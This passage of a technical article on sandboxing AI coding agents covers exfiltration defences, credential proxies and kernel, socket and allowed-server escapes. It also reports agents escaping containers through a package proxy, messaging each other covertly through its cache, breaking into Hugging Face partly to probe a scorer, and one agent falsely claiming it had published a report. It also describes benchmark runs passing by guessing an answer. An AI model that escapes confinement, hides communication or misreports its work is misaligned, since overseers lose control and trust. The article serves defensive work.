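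The exact contract named one server and one path there, and allowed only four fixed texts. A later version, the normalised contract, allowed for differences in formatting. It treated several ways of writing a line break as the same, removed spaces and line breaks from the attachment, decoded it, and compared the result with the public file byte for byte. All of these runs used SafeAgents and OpenShell:

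| Delivery | Attacks that delivered the secret | Harmless reports delivered |
|---|---|---|
| No host delivery | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Host delivery without a contract | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Host delivery with the exact contract | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Host delivery with the normalised contract | 0/2 | 2/2 |

The exact contract blocked the harmless reports because the README showed a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, and the model copied those two characters where the contract required a real line break. After all four refusals, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A developer therefore needs to check the proxy's log or the receiving server instead of relying on the agent's summary.

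Singh and Srinivasa designed the normalised contract after seeing this failure and tested it in only four runs. An earlier attempt with the same step limit also blocked both attacks, but one harmless run reached the limit before it tried to publish anything. The contract ignores spacing inside the attachment, so a script could hide data in the spaces if the host program forwards the request exactly as the agent wrote it. The host program would prevent this by sending a fresh copy of the approved message instead.

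This method gives the tightest control over content, but it works only for messages whose format can be fixed in advance, such as a build status or a test result. It doesn't work for source code or pull request descriptions, which a coding agent spends much of its time producing.

### Rules for each account

Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak with a proxy in the virtual machine that decrypts requests to `api.anthropic.com` and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. If injected instructions supply an attacker's key, the proxy refuses the request. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

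The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. Code in the machine must therefore not be able to alter or bypass the proxy.

A similar rule would stop the set-up script's upload to GitHub, since the script used the attacker's token. It would rarely block legitimate work, because an agent seldom needs to use a stranger's account. The main drawback is the work of building and maintaining the rule. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and someone has to learn how each approved service identifies its customers and update the rule when that changes.

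The rule doesn't help if the attacker can read what the developer's own account posts. For example, the script could post the secret as a comment on a public issue, and the proxy would add the developer's token to the request. To prevent this, the proxy must also restrict request paths and methods. In Darktrace's test, the requests carried the victim's own credentials, so a check on the account alone would have allowed them.

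Darktrace also found that an ordinary Claude API key gives access to the shared text files, while Claude's OAuth login tokens don't. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommends OAuth where a platform supports it, and otherwise short-lived keys with narrow permissions. He also suggests watching for agents exchanging unusual amounts of data with their provider, which might reveal a large theft but would probably miss a single password.

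### No sending after a sensitive read

A harness can also stop an agent from sending anything once it has read a secret, which removes the need to recognise a disguised secret in later requests. Singh and Srinivasa added this rule to the guard, sandbox and host delivery in their 72-run study. Once the agent asked to read `.env` with its file-reading tool, the harness refused all further web requests and shell commands.

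With this rule, none of the six attacked runs caused harm. Two runs caused harm under host delivery without the rule, and two under host delivery with line matching, which missed both encoded copies of `.env`. But the rule also stopped both harmless runs in which the agent inspected `.env` and then had to publish a public file. The harness refused five web requests and five shell commands in those runs, and at least four of the commands only encoded the public file. The agent completed two of the six harmless runs with the rule, four under host delivery without it, and two in a sandbox with no network.

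A coding agent would probably trigger such a rule frequently, because starting or testing an application often involves reading its settings. The rule would then stop the agent from installing packages or opening pull requests for the rest of the session. The harness would also need an exception for its own traffic to the model provider.

The tested version also has a serious gap. It reacts only when the agent names `.env` in its file-reading tool, so it misses shell commands that read the same file and reads through a link. The set-up script could copy the secret into a harmless-looking file without triggering the rule, and the agent could then send that file. Closing the gap would require detecting reads in the kernel, when the file is opened. If the system also tracked secret data through programs, as CompGuard is designed to do, it could let unrelated requests continue.

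The same separation can be made before a session starts. Commey suggests that no single agent should have both sensitive data and a way to send it out. For automated workflows, Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching secrets, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that answers public bug reports would then have no access to secrets, and one that deploys software with a secret key wouldn't read public comments. Ordinary coding sessions are harder to divide, because one job may involve a stranger's code, the project's `.env` file and a push to GitHub.

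## Attacks on the boundary itself: kernel, local services and allowed servers

Even with good rules, a more capable attacker can get past the sandbox and the proxy, because both depend on other software that a sandboxed command can reach. That software includes the kernel, services on the same machine that take requests over a socket, and the servers that the proxy allows.

### One kernel for every program

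A command in a bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt sandbox makes system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. That kernel also enforces the sandbox's limits, so a command that exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel can remove those limits. The set-up script could then read `~/.aws/credentials` even if the read policy blocked it.

Containers share the host's kernel too, and they add a container runtime, the program that sets up each container's namespaces and starts the container. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw (CVE-2024-21626) in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes rely on. The flaw left a container with an open file descriptor for a directory on the host. A mount namespace changes where a path leads, but an open descriptor already points to its directory, so a specially built container could use it to reach the host's files. The bug was in runc rather than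 the kernel, and runc's developers have since fixed it.

Researchers still find kernel flaws regularly. At the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest in May, four attacks raised an ordinary user's privileges on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, though one relied partly on a known bug (Childs, 2026). Two entries also broke out of containers through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. The Linux attacks started from a normal account, so it's unclear how many would have worked from inside an agent's sandbox. A seccomp filter can make some flaws unreachable by refusing the system calls that lead to them. User namespaces make more flaws reachable, because they let ordinary programs use kernel features that normally require administrator rights.

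An attacker may not need much expertise of their own. Rashidi reports that capable frontier models found and exploited known weaknesses planted in containers for the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark.

### Services that act for the sandboxed command

Docker's background service usually runs as root and takes requests over a Unix socket. Any program that can use the socket can have the service start a container with a host directory mounted in it. The sandbox's limits don't cover the service or the containers it starts, so a set-up script that can reach the socket can have the developer's home directory mounted in a new container and read the AWS keys from there.

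WSL2 has a similar route on Windows. When a Linux program starts a Windows program, WSL passes the request to the Windows host over a Unix socket, and the new program runs outside the Linux sandbox. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox blocks this, so developers have to run commands that need Windows programs outside the sandbox.

On Linux, the Dependencies tab of Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel shows whether the optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets is available. The filter can't distinguish sockets by path, so developers must allow all sockets or none. On macOS, they can allow particular sockets with the `allowUnixSockets` setting. Before allowing any socket, they should consider everything the service behind it can do, because the script can request any of it.

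Docker can also run without administrator rights, but this does little to protect credentials, because the service still has the developer's own permissions and can read `~/.aws/credentials`. It is safer to run a separate Docker service inside a virtual machine that holds none of the developer's keys.

### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

An allowed server can give a sandboxed program access to everything the server can reach. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the tests without the safety classifiers it uses in its products.

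Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog Artifactory, a package proxy that fetches packages from public registries and stores copies. This was partly a safety measure, since the containers didn't have to contact the registries themselves. But the package proxy had an internet connection, and agents found flaws that let them send their own requests through it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives this sequence:

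| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs first make the package proxy contact outside servers for them |
| 26 June | Agents use another flaw to gain administrator rights on the package proxy |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the package proxy offline, rebuilds it and blocks the vulnerable routes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt package proxy |
| 9 July | An agent gains full control of the virtual machine around its container, fails to reach the internet directly, and gets out through the package proxy |
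| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert, connects its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused a connection from an agent even though it had full control of the virtual machine around its container. The agent then got past the controls through a server they allowed, a route that stronger container isolation would not have closed.

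At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production machines for processing datasets, took full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The package proxy also let agents communicate with each other, although each was meant to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the proxy. Agents posted messages by creating directories in the proxy's cache, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

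A developer might give one agent access to secrets and let another send data out. If both can write to the same package cache, the first can pass a secret to the second without breaking any rule about files or hosts.

METR's counts are approximate, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. It also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of how the package proxy failed is OpenAI's own.

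These agents acted without planted instructions. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. An internal research model trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's normal harness and system prompt could cut the rate of attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the original.

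That result suggests an ordinary coding session is much less likely to lead to this by accident. It is less reassuring about an attacker who steers the model, and offers no reassurance about a hostile script that contains a working exploit, because the script doesn't need the model to carry out the attack.

### Choosing which servers to allow

People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they should also consider what each server can reach, because a program that takes over the server gains that access. The same problem affects build machines and hosted sandboxes that run untrusted code behind an allowlist.

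GitLab makes four recommendations, and OpenAI's experience helps show how much each can do:

| GitLab's recommendation | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Block functions that a program installing packages never uses, such as administration and token renewal | OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes, but agents got out through another flaw two days later |
| Let the package proxy connect only to the registries it serves | The package proxy could contact arbitrary servers, so flaws in it led to the open internet |
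| Monitor the package proxy for long connections, bulk uploads, repeated requests for missing packages, and any use of administrative functions | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| Treat every internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet | Many agents shared one login to the package proxy, which they used to obtain administrator rights |

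Before OpenAI's report appeared, GitLab wrote that the token renewal flaw was used in the July escape. OpenAI says that flaw was used on 26 June and that a separate one let agents out in July.

Limiting the package proxy's own connections is probably the most valuable of the four, because it doesn't depend on predicting where the next flaw will be. A separate firewall has to enforce the limit, since OpenAI's agents were able to run their own commands on the package proxy. Even then, some leaks would remain possible. For example, if a permitted registry accepts uploads, an attacker could publish a secret there in a package.

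Some allowed servers provide a way out even when they have no security flaw. In May, agents at OpenAI had limited web access through a controlled cache. They used Hugging Face credentials exposed online to set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's application hosting, then sent a Google search through it. In July, agents also used a public screenshot service, which visits any address a user supplies and returns an image of the page. Allowlisting a host that runs customers' programs or fetches pages on request can therefore give agents access to much of the internet.

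The egress proxy needs the same scrutiny as any other server on the list. Every sandboxed command can send it requests, and it has the outside connection that the sandbox lacks. If the proxy injects credentials, an attacker who took it over would also gain the keys. The Docker Sandboxes flaw showed that such a proxy can leak keys even without a takeover.

In response to the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. It is also adding two independent layers of network control for risky workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It prevents workloads from changing their own network limits. METR's investigation did not cover these changes.

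### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

The coding agents that developers install also have flaws in their boundaries. At its Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, the Zero Day Initiative required contestants to attack an agent through something they controlled, such as a repository or web page, and run code of their choice outside the agent's sandbox and permissions.

Childs reports these results for the three coding agents:

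| Agent | Attempts | Succeeded with a new flaw | Succeeded with a known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A fourth entry against an Anthropic product targeted Claude Desktop and also used a known flaw. The organisers pay less for a flaw that the vendor or an earlier contestant already knew about, but the attack still worked on the version in the contest. All three attacks on Claude Code succeeded, so its lack of new flaws is not evidence that it was safer. There were also too few entries to rank the products.

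These results are harder to interpret for operating-system sandboxes. The agents ran on Windows 11 or macOS, so the contest didn't test bubblewrap or Landlock. They also ran with default settings, and Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default and doesn't support native Windows. The attacks on Claude Code may therefore only have had to get past its permission checks.

Only one of the published results for Codex names a specific type of flaw, a failure to neutralise special characters in input. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) gives some general causes but withholds the details until the vendors' disclosure period ends. It attributes the problems in all three agents to common developer tools with too many powerful features, and to asking users to accept risks they couldn't judge. This explanation fits the flaws in git settings and approval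 prompts that other researchers have published. Together, these findings suggest that attackers often get out through a trusted tool or an approval prompt, which is usually easier than breaking the kernel.

### gVisor and virtual machines

On 19 July, in an incident at OpenAI separate from the attack on Hugging Face, agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take full control of its host machine. From there they moved to other parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

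NVIDIA recommends running the sandbox in a virtual machine so that its kernel is separate from the host's. A hostile command that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to escape to the host. gVisor, an open-source sandbox for containers, reduces the host kernel's exposure in a different way.

**gVisor** puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the command and the host. It handles the command's system calls and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. This prevents the command from exploiting many Linux flaws, because it can't run the faulty code. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then exploit a flaw in the host's kernel through the calls gVisor still makes.

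gVisor has no separate operating system to boot, so it starts much like a container. The main cost comes from the extra work on system calls, especially those that open files. Installing packages or building a large project can involve many thousands of small files, so these jobs may slow down noticeably. Some programs also fail because gVisor doesn't support every Linux feature.

**Micro virtual machines** run a complete guest kernel but simulate only a few devices, such as a disk and a network card, which leaves less code to attack. The command's system calls go to the guest kernel, so to reach the host an attacker has to find a flaw in the simulated devices or in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Each machine has to boot a kernel before the first command runs, but a small kernel with few devices boots quickly, and keeping a machine ready between commands avoids most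 of the wait.

**Full virtual machines** simulate a more complete computer and can run almost any operating system, which helps if a project has to build on Windows. They usually take the longest to start and use the most memory. Their extra devices give an attacker more code to search for flaws, so a full virtual machine isn't necessarily safer than a small one.

In either kind of virtual machine, the agent needs a way to reach the project's files. If the developer copies the project in, builds can use the virtual machine's own disk at close to normal speed, but someone has to copy the changes back. A shared folder avoids the copying but makes each file operation slower, because the request crosses to the host. The program that serves the folder is another piece of host software that hostile code can attack.

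Hypervisors can also fail. Childs reports that on the last day of Pwn2Own, a contestant escaped from a virtual machine on VMware ESXi, a hypervisor for servers, and ran code in another virtual machine on the same host. The contest also offered $100,000 for an escape from Firecracker, which runs micro virtual machines, but the daily results list no attempt.

All of these options make the host's kernel harder to attack, but they don't prevent the other attacks. An agent in a virtual machine that shares the workspace with the host can still write a file that the developer's editor later runs. If the virtual machine can reach the host's Docker socket, the agent can still send commands to Docker on the host. The agent can also still leak project data through an approved server, because it needs to read the project and contact that server to do its work.

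## What confinement costs in completed tasks, money and prompts

Limits that stop an attack can also stop ordinary work. Without a network, Singh and Srinivasa's agent failed all 12 harmless runs that needed one, and ZTAC completed only four of seven longer workflows. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a larger scale with a test called Boundary-Bench. The test ran 12 pairings of a model and a harness on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as building a program from source or setting up a web server. Each pairing attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 scored runs.

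### Three levels of restriction

Each policy keeps the limits of the one before it and adds more:

| Policy | Account | Where the agent can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Everywhere | Open |
| Non-root | Ordinary user who can't become administrator | Wherever that user normally can | Open |
| Strictest | The same, with further privileges removed | The workspace, temporary directories and the harness's own directories | 205 domains, through a proxy |

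The 205 domains come mainly from the default list for Claude Code on the web and include the major code hosts and package registries. Davidovich and colleagues added none for particular tasks, although the benchmark's own solutions use 21 domains that aren't on the list. The list still allows risky destinations such as `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that any Amazon customer can rent, so an attacker could collect a stolen secret there.

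None of the policies adds limits on reading files. The test therefore measured the effect of limits on writing, networking and privileges, but not the effect of hiding credentials or the home directory.

Before each run, probes check that the limits work. Some probes attempt a forbidden operation directly. Others try to get around a limit, for example by starting a child process or connecting to a raw IP address. A third group confirms that permitted operations still succeed, which the early Aegis OS tests did not check. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard that sandbox and start a new one, so a faulty set-up doesn't count as a failure by the agent.

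The agents received no warning about the limits and encountered them only as ordinary errors, such as a 403 from the proxy or a read-only file system message.

### Lost tasks and higher bills

Under the strictest policy, all 12 pairings completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%:

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Rise in cost, control to strictest |
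|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |
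| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 30.8% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34.4% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most, from $46.20 to $123.49 for one pass through all the tasks. Luna's cost rose the least, and its success rate fell by 18.0 points. With only three attempts per task, small differences between rows mean little. The Fable 5 row describes a mixture of models, because Anthropic's safety system passed 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5 on to Opus 4.8.

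Most of the drop in success occurred when the agents lost administrator rights. Averaged over the 12 pairings, success fell by 12.3 points under the non-root policy and by another 2.0 under the strictest one. Four pairings did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the non-root one, probably by chance.

Many of the benchmark's solutions install software as administrator in a disposable container, whereas an agent on a developer's own machine normally runs as an ordinary user already. The further drop of two points is therefore a better guide to how much network and write limits would reduce task completion on a laptop, though only a rough one. The strictest policy changes the network, the file system and the remaining privileges together, so it's unclear from the results which limit caused the drop.

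The strictest policy also makes seven of the 89 tasks impossible. Six require the agent to write to a protected system directory, and the seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which isn't on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 can still be solved. The benchmark's own solutions worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new ones for the remaining 32. On these 82 tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

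Scoring errors raised some results and lowered others. Thirteen runs passed the impossible Hugging Face task because the agent gave the expected number, perhaps from memory, without obtaining the data, and the scorer checked only the number. The checks for two other tasks looked for a program only in the usual system locations, so agents that had built it correctly in the workspace failed. Correcting those two checks would raise average success under the strictest policy by about one point.

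### How the extra failures arise

On the 82 solvable tasks, the agents seldom gave up early. They more often ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution:

| Policy | Runs that succeeded | Runs that timed out | Runs with a wrong solution | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

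Timeouts account for about 59% of the added failures and wrong solutions for 37%. Most of the extra timeouts came from the four models that ran in Terminus-2. When the added failures came from Codex pairings, the agent had almost always finished in time but with a wrong solution.

One statistics task shows how a limit can lead to a wrong solution. The agent had to install a package for the programming language R and use it to estimate some values. In 31 of 36 runs, the proxy blocked the main servers for R packages, and agents searched other sources until they found the package in an Ubuntu repository on the allowlist. The estimates were correct in all but two runs, but every run failed because each agent had installed the package in a directory that only its own script was set to use, so the scorer couldn't load it in a new session.

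Workarounds like this also explain most of the extra cost. The researchers ran Luna in Codex 100 times on each of two tasks, both without limits and under the strictest policy. The strictest policy roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. In nearly all the restricted runs, the agent abandoned a blocked route and built its tools from source or looked for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

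An organisation can predict much of the drop in success and rise in cost by replaying known solutions under its policy before it runs any agent. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy, the success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and cost rose by an average of 14%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and cost rose to 2.59 times its original level.

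Agents ran into the network restrictions most often. Among 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest policy, 500 had a network request refused, compared with 283 that lacked a privilege and 158 that tried to write to a protected location. Those 500 runs averaged 10.5 refused requests each. Some of these requests were automatic, because package installers often retry failed downloads on their own.

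### Swapping harnesses

To separate the model's effect from the harness's, Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna and Grok 4.5 in each other's harness:

| Model | Harness | Success, control | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| Luna | Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | $12.85 | $10.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | $61.69 | $122.32 |
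| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |

Grok 4.5 cost far more than Luna in both harnesses, so the model accounts for much of the spending. The harness also matters, because Grok 4.5's success rate fell 13.9 points in Codex but only 7.1 in Grok Build. Luna became cheaper under the strictest policy in Grok Build, but it solved too few tasks there for this to be a saving. A team choosing an agent should therefore test the model and harness together under its own policy.

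Harnesses can also give the model information about the sandbox, which Boundary-Bench withheld by design. In Cursor's tests, described in Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026), the agent kept repeating a blocked command until the developers changed the harness to name the limit responsible and, in some cases, suggest asking for wider access. Haugland reports a significant improvement in the scores but gives no numbers. Boundary-Bench may therefore overstate how much confinement hinders agents in products that explain their limits. Such explanations can also lead to more requests to leave the sandbox, which someone has to judge.

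### Everyday breakages and their workarounds

Ordinary development tools also fail in sandboxes. Anthropic lists common cases for Claude Code, and some of the remedies give back part of the access that the sandbox took away:

| What fails | Workaround | What the workaround opens |
|---|---|---|
| `docker` commands | Run `docker` outside the sandbox | Docker's access to the host |
| Jest, a JavaScript test runner, when it uses the file watcher Watchman | Run Jest without Watchman | Nothing |
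| Certificate checks in `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform`, which are written in Go, on macOS | Run these tools outside the sandbox | The developer's files and an unfiltered network, for these tools |
| `kubectl` and other tools that write outside the project | Allow writes to another directory | That directory, for every sandboxed command |
| Tools that need an unlisted host | Approve the host | That host, for other commands too |
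| bubblewrap in an unprivileged container | Use a weaker mode | Information about other processes in the container |

Running a tool outside the sandbox is risky even if the tool is trustworthy. Terraform, which sets up cloud servers, follows configuration files in the workspace, and those files can name programs to run. A sandboxed script could edit them to name a program of its choice, which would run outside the sandbox the next time the agent ran `terraform` there.

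An extra writable directory can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's example allows writes to `~/.kube`, where `kubectl`, a tool for managing groups of servers, keeps its settings. Those settings can name a program for `kubectl` to start, so a script could add one that runs when the developer later uses `kubectl`. Anthropic advises users to check that a new file exception doesn't undo the network limits, and that a new network exception doesn't undo the file limits.

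Cursor has had similar problems. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and seccomp on Linux, and the Linux version inside WSL2 on Windows. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported failed DNS lookups, trouble with a text-search tool, a sandbox that wouldn't start with the zsh shell on macOS, and a failed start-up check on Linux. We can't tell from these reports how often such failures occur.

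Sandboxing usually adds little running time. Anthropic describes the overhead as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Cursor rejected virtual machines on macOS because they started too slowly and used too much memory. On Linux, the slowest part of Cursor's sandbox is finding and covering the files that the user has told it to ignore.

### Fewer permission prompts

In return, a sandbox lets the harness run more commands without asking the user, because the operating system limits what those commands can do. Claude Code's original design had no sandbox and asked the user to approve most commands, so users got into the habit of approving prompts without reading them (approval fatigue).

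In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic hasn't published how it measured this or how many users or commands the figure covers. The report also says that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts, but the number of prompts doesn't measure safety. A later account from Anthropic indicates that the figure comes from a sandbox with loose rules on reading files, and stricter rules might bring back some prompts.

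No independent measurement confirms the 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) repeats it as Anthropic's claim and adds that automatic approval depends on a correctly configured sandbox. According to Haugland, Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but this figure also lacks a published method. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is a reduction in prompts and the second a reduction in stops, and the products may have asked for approval at different points without sandboxing.

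The evidence suggests that many developers don't read permission prompts carefully, which makes removing the prompts a less serious loss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline could reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had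 less to lose than in their own projects. Anthropic published the results to promote an alternative to manual approval.

Independent research supports this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically. Prompts that gave users too little information to make a decision contributed to 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

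Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A sandbox could be a large improvement for those users even if it breaks some tools, but they may turn it off if it breaks too many.

Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a reviewing model, also reduces prompts and doesn't require a sandbox. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure access for each new capability. Auto mode needs less configuration and blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. OpenAI combines the two approaches in Codex's Auto-review mode, where a separate agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox.

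A reviewing model can miss thefts, so it doesn't replace the sandbox. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of auto mode in which the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the output of those calls. Like a check on the command text, it could miss a theft hidden inside the set-up script. Developers can use auto mode and the sandbox together, so that the kernel still blocks access to a protected credentials file if the reviewer lets the script run.
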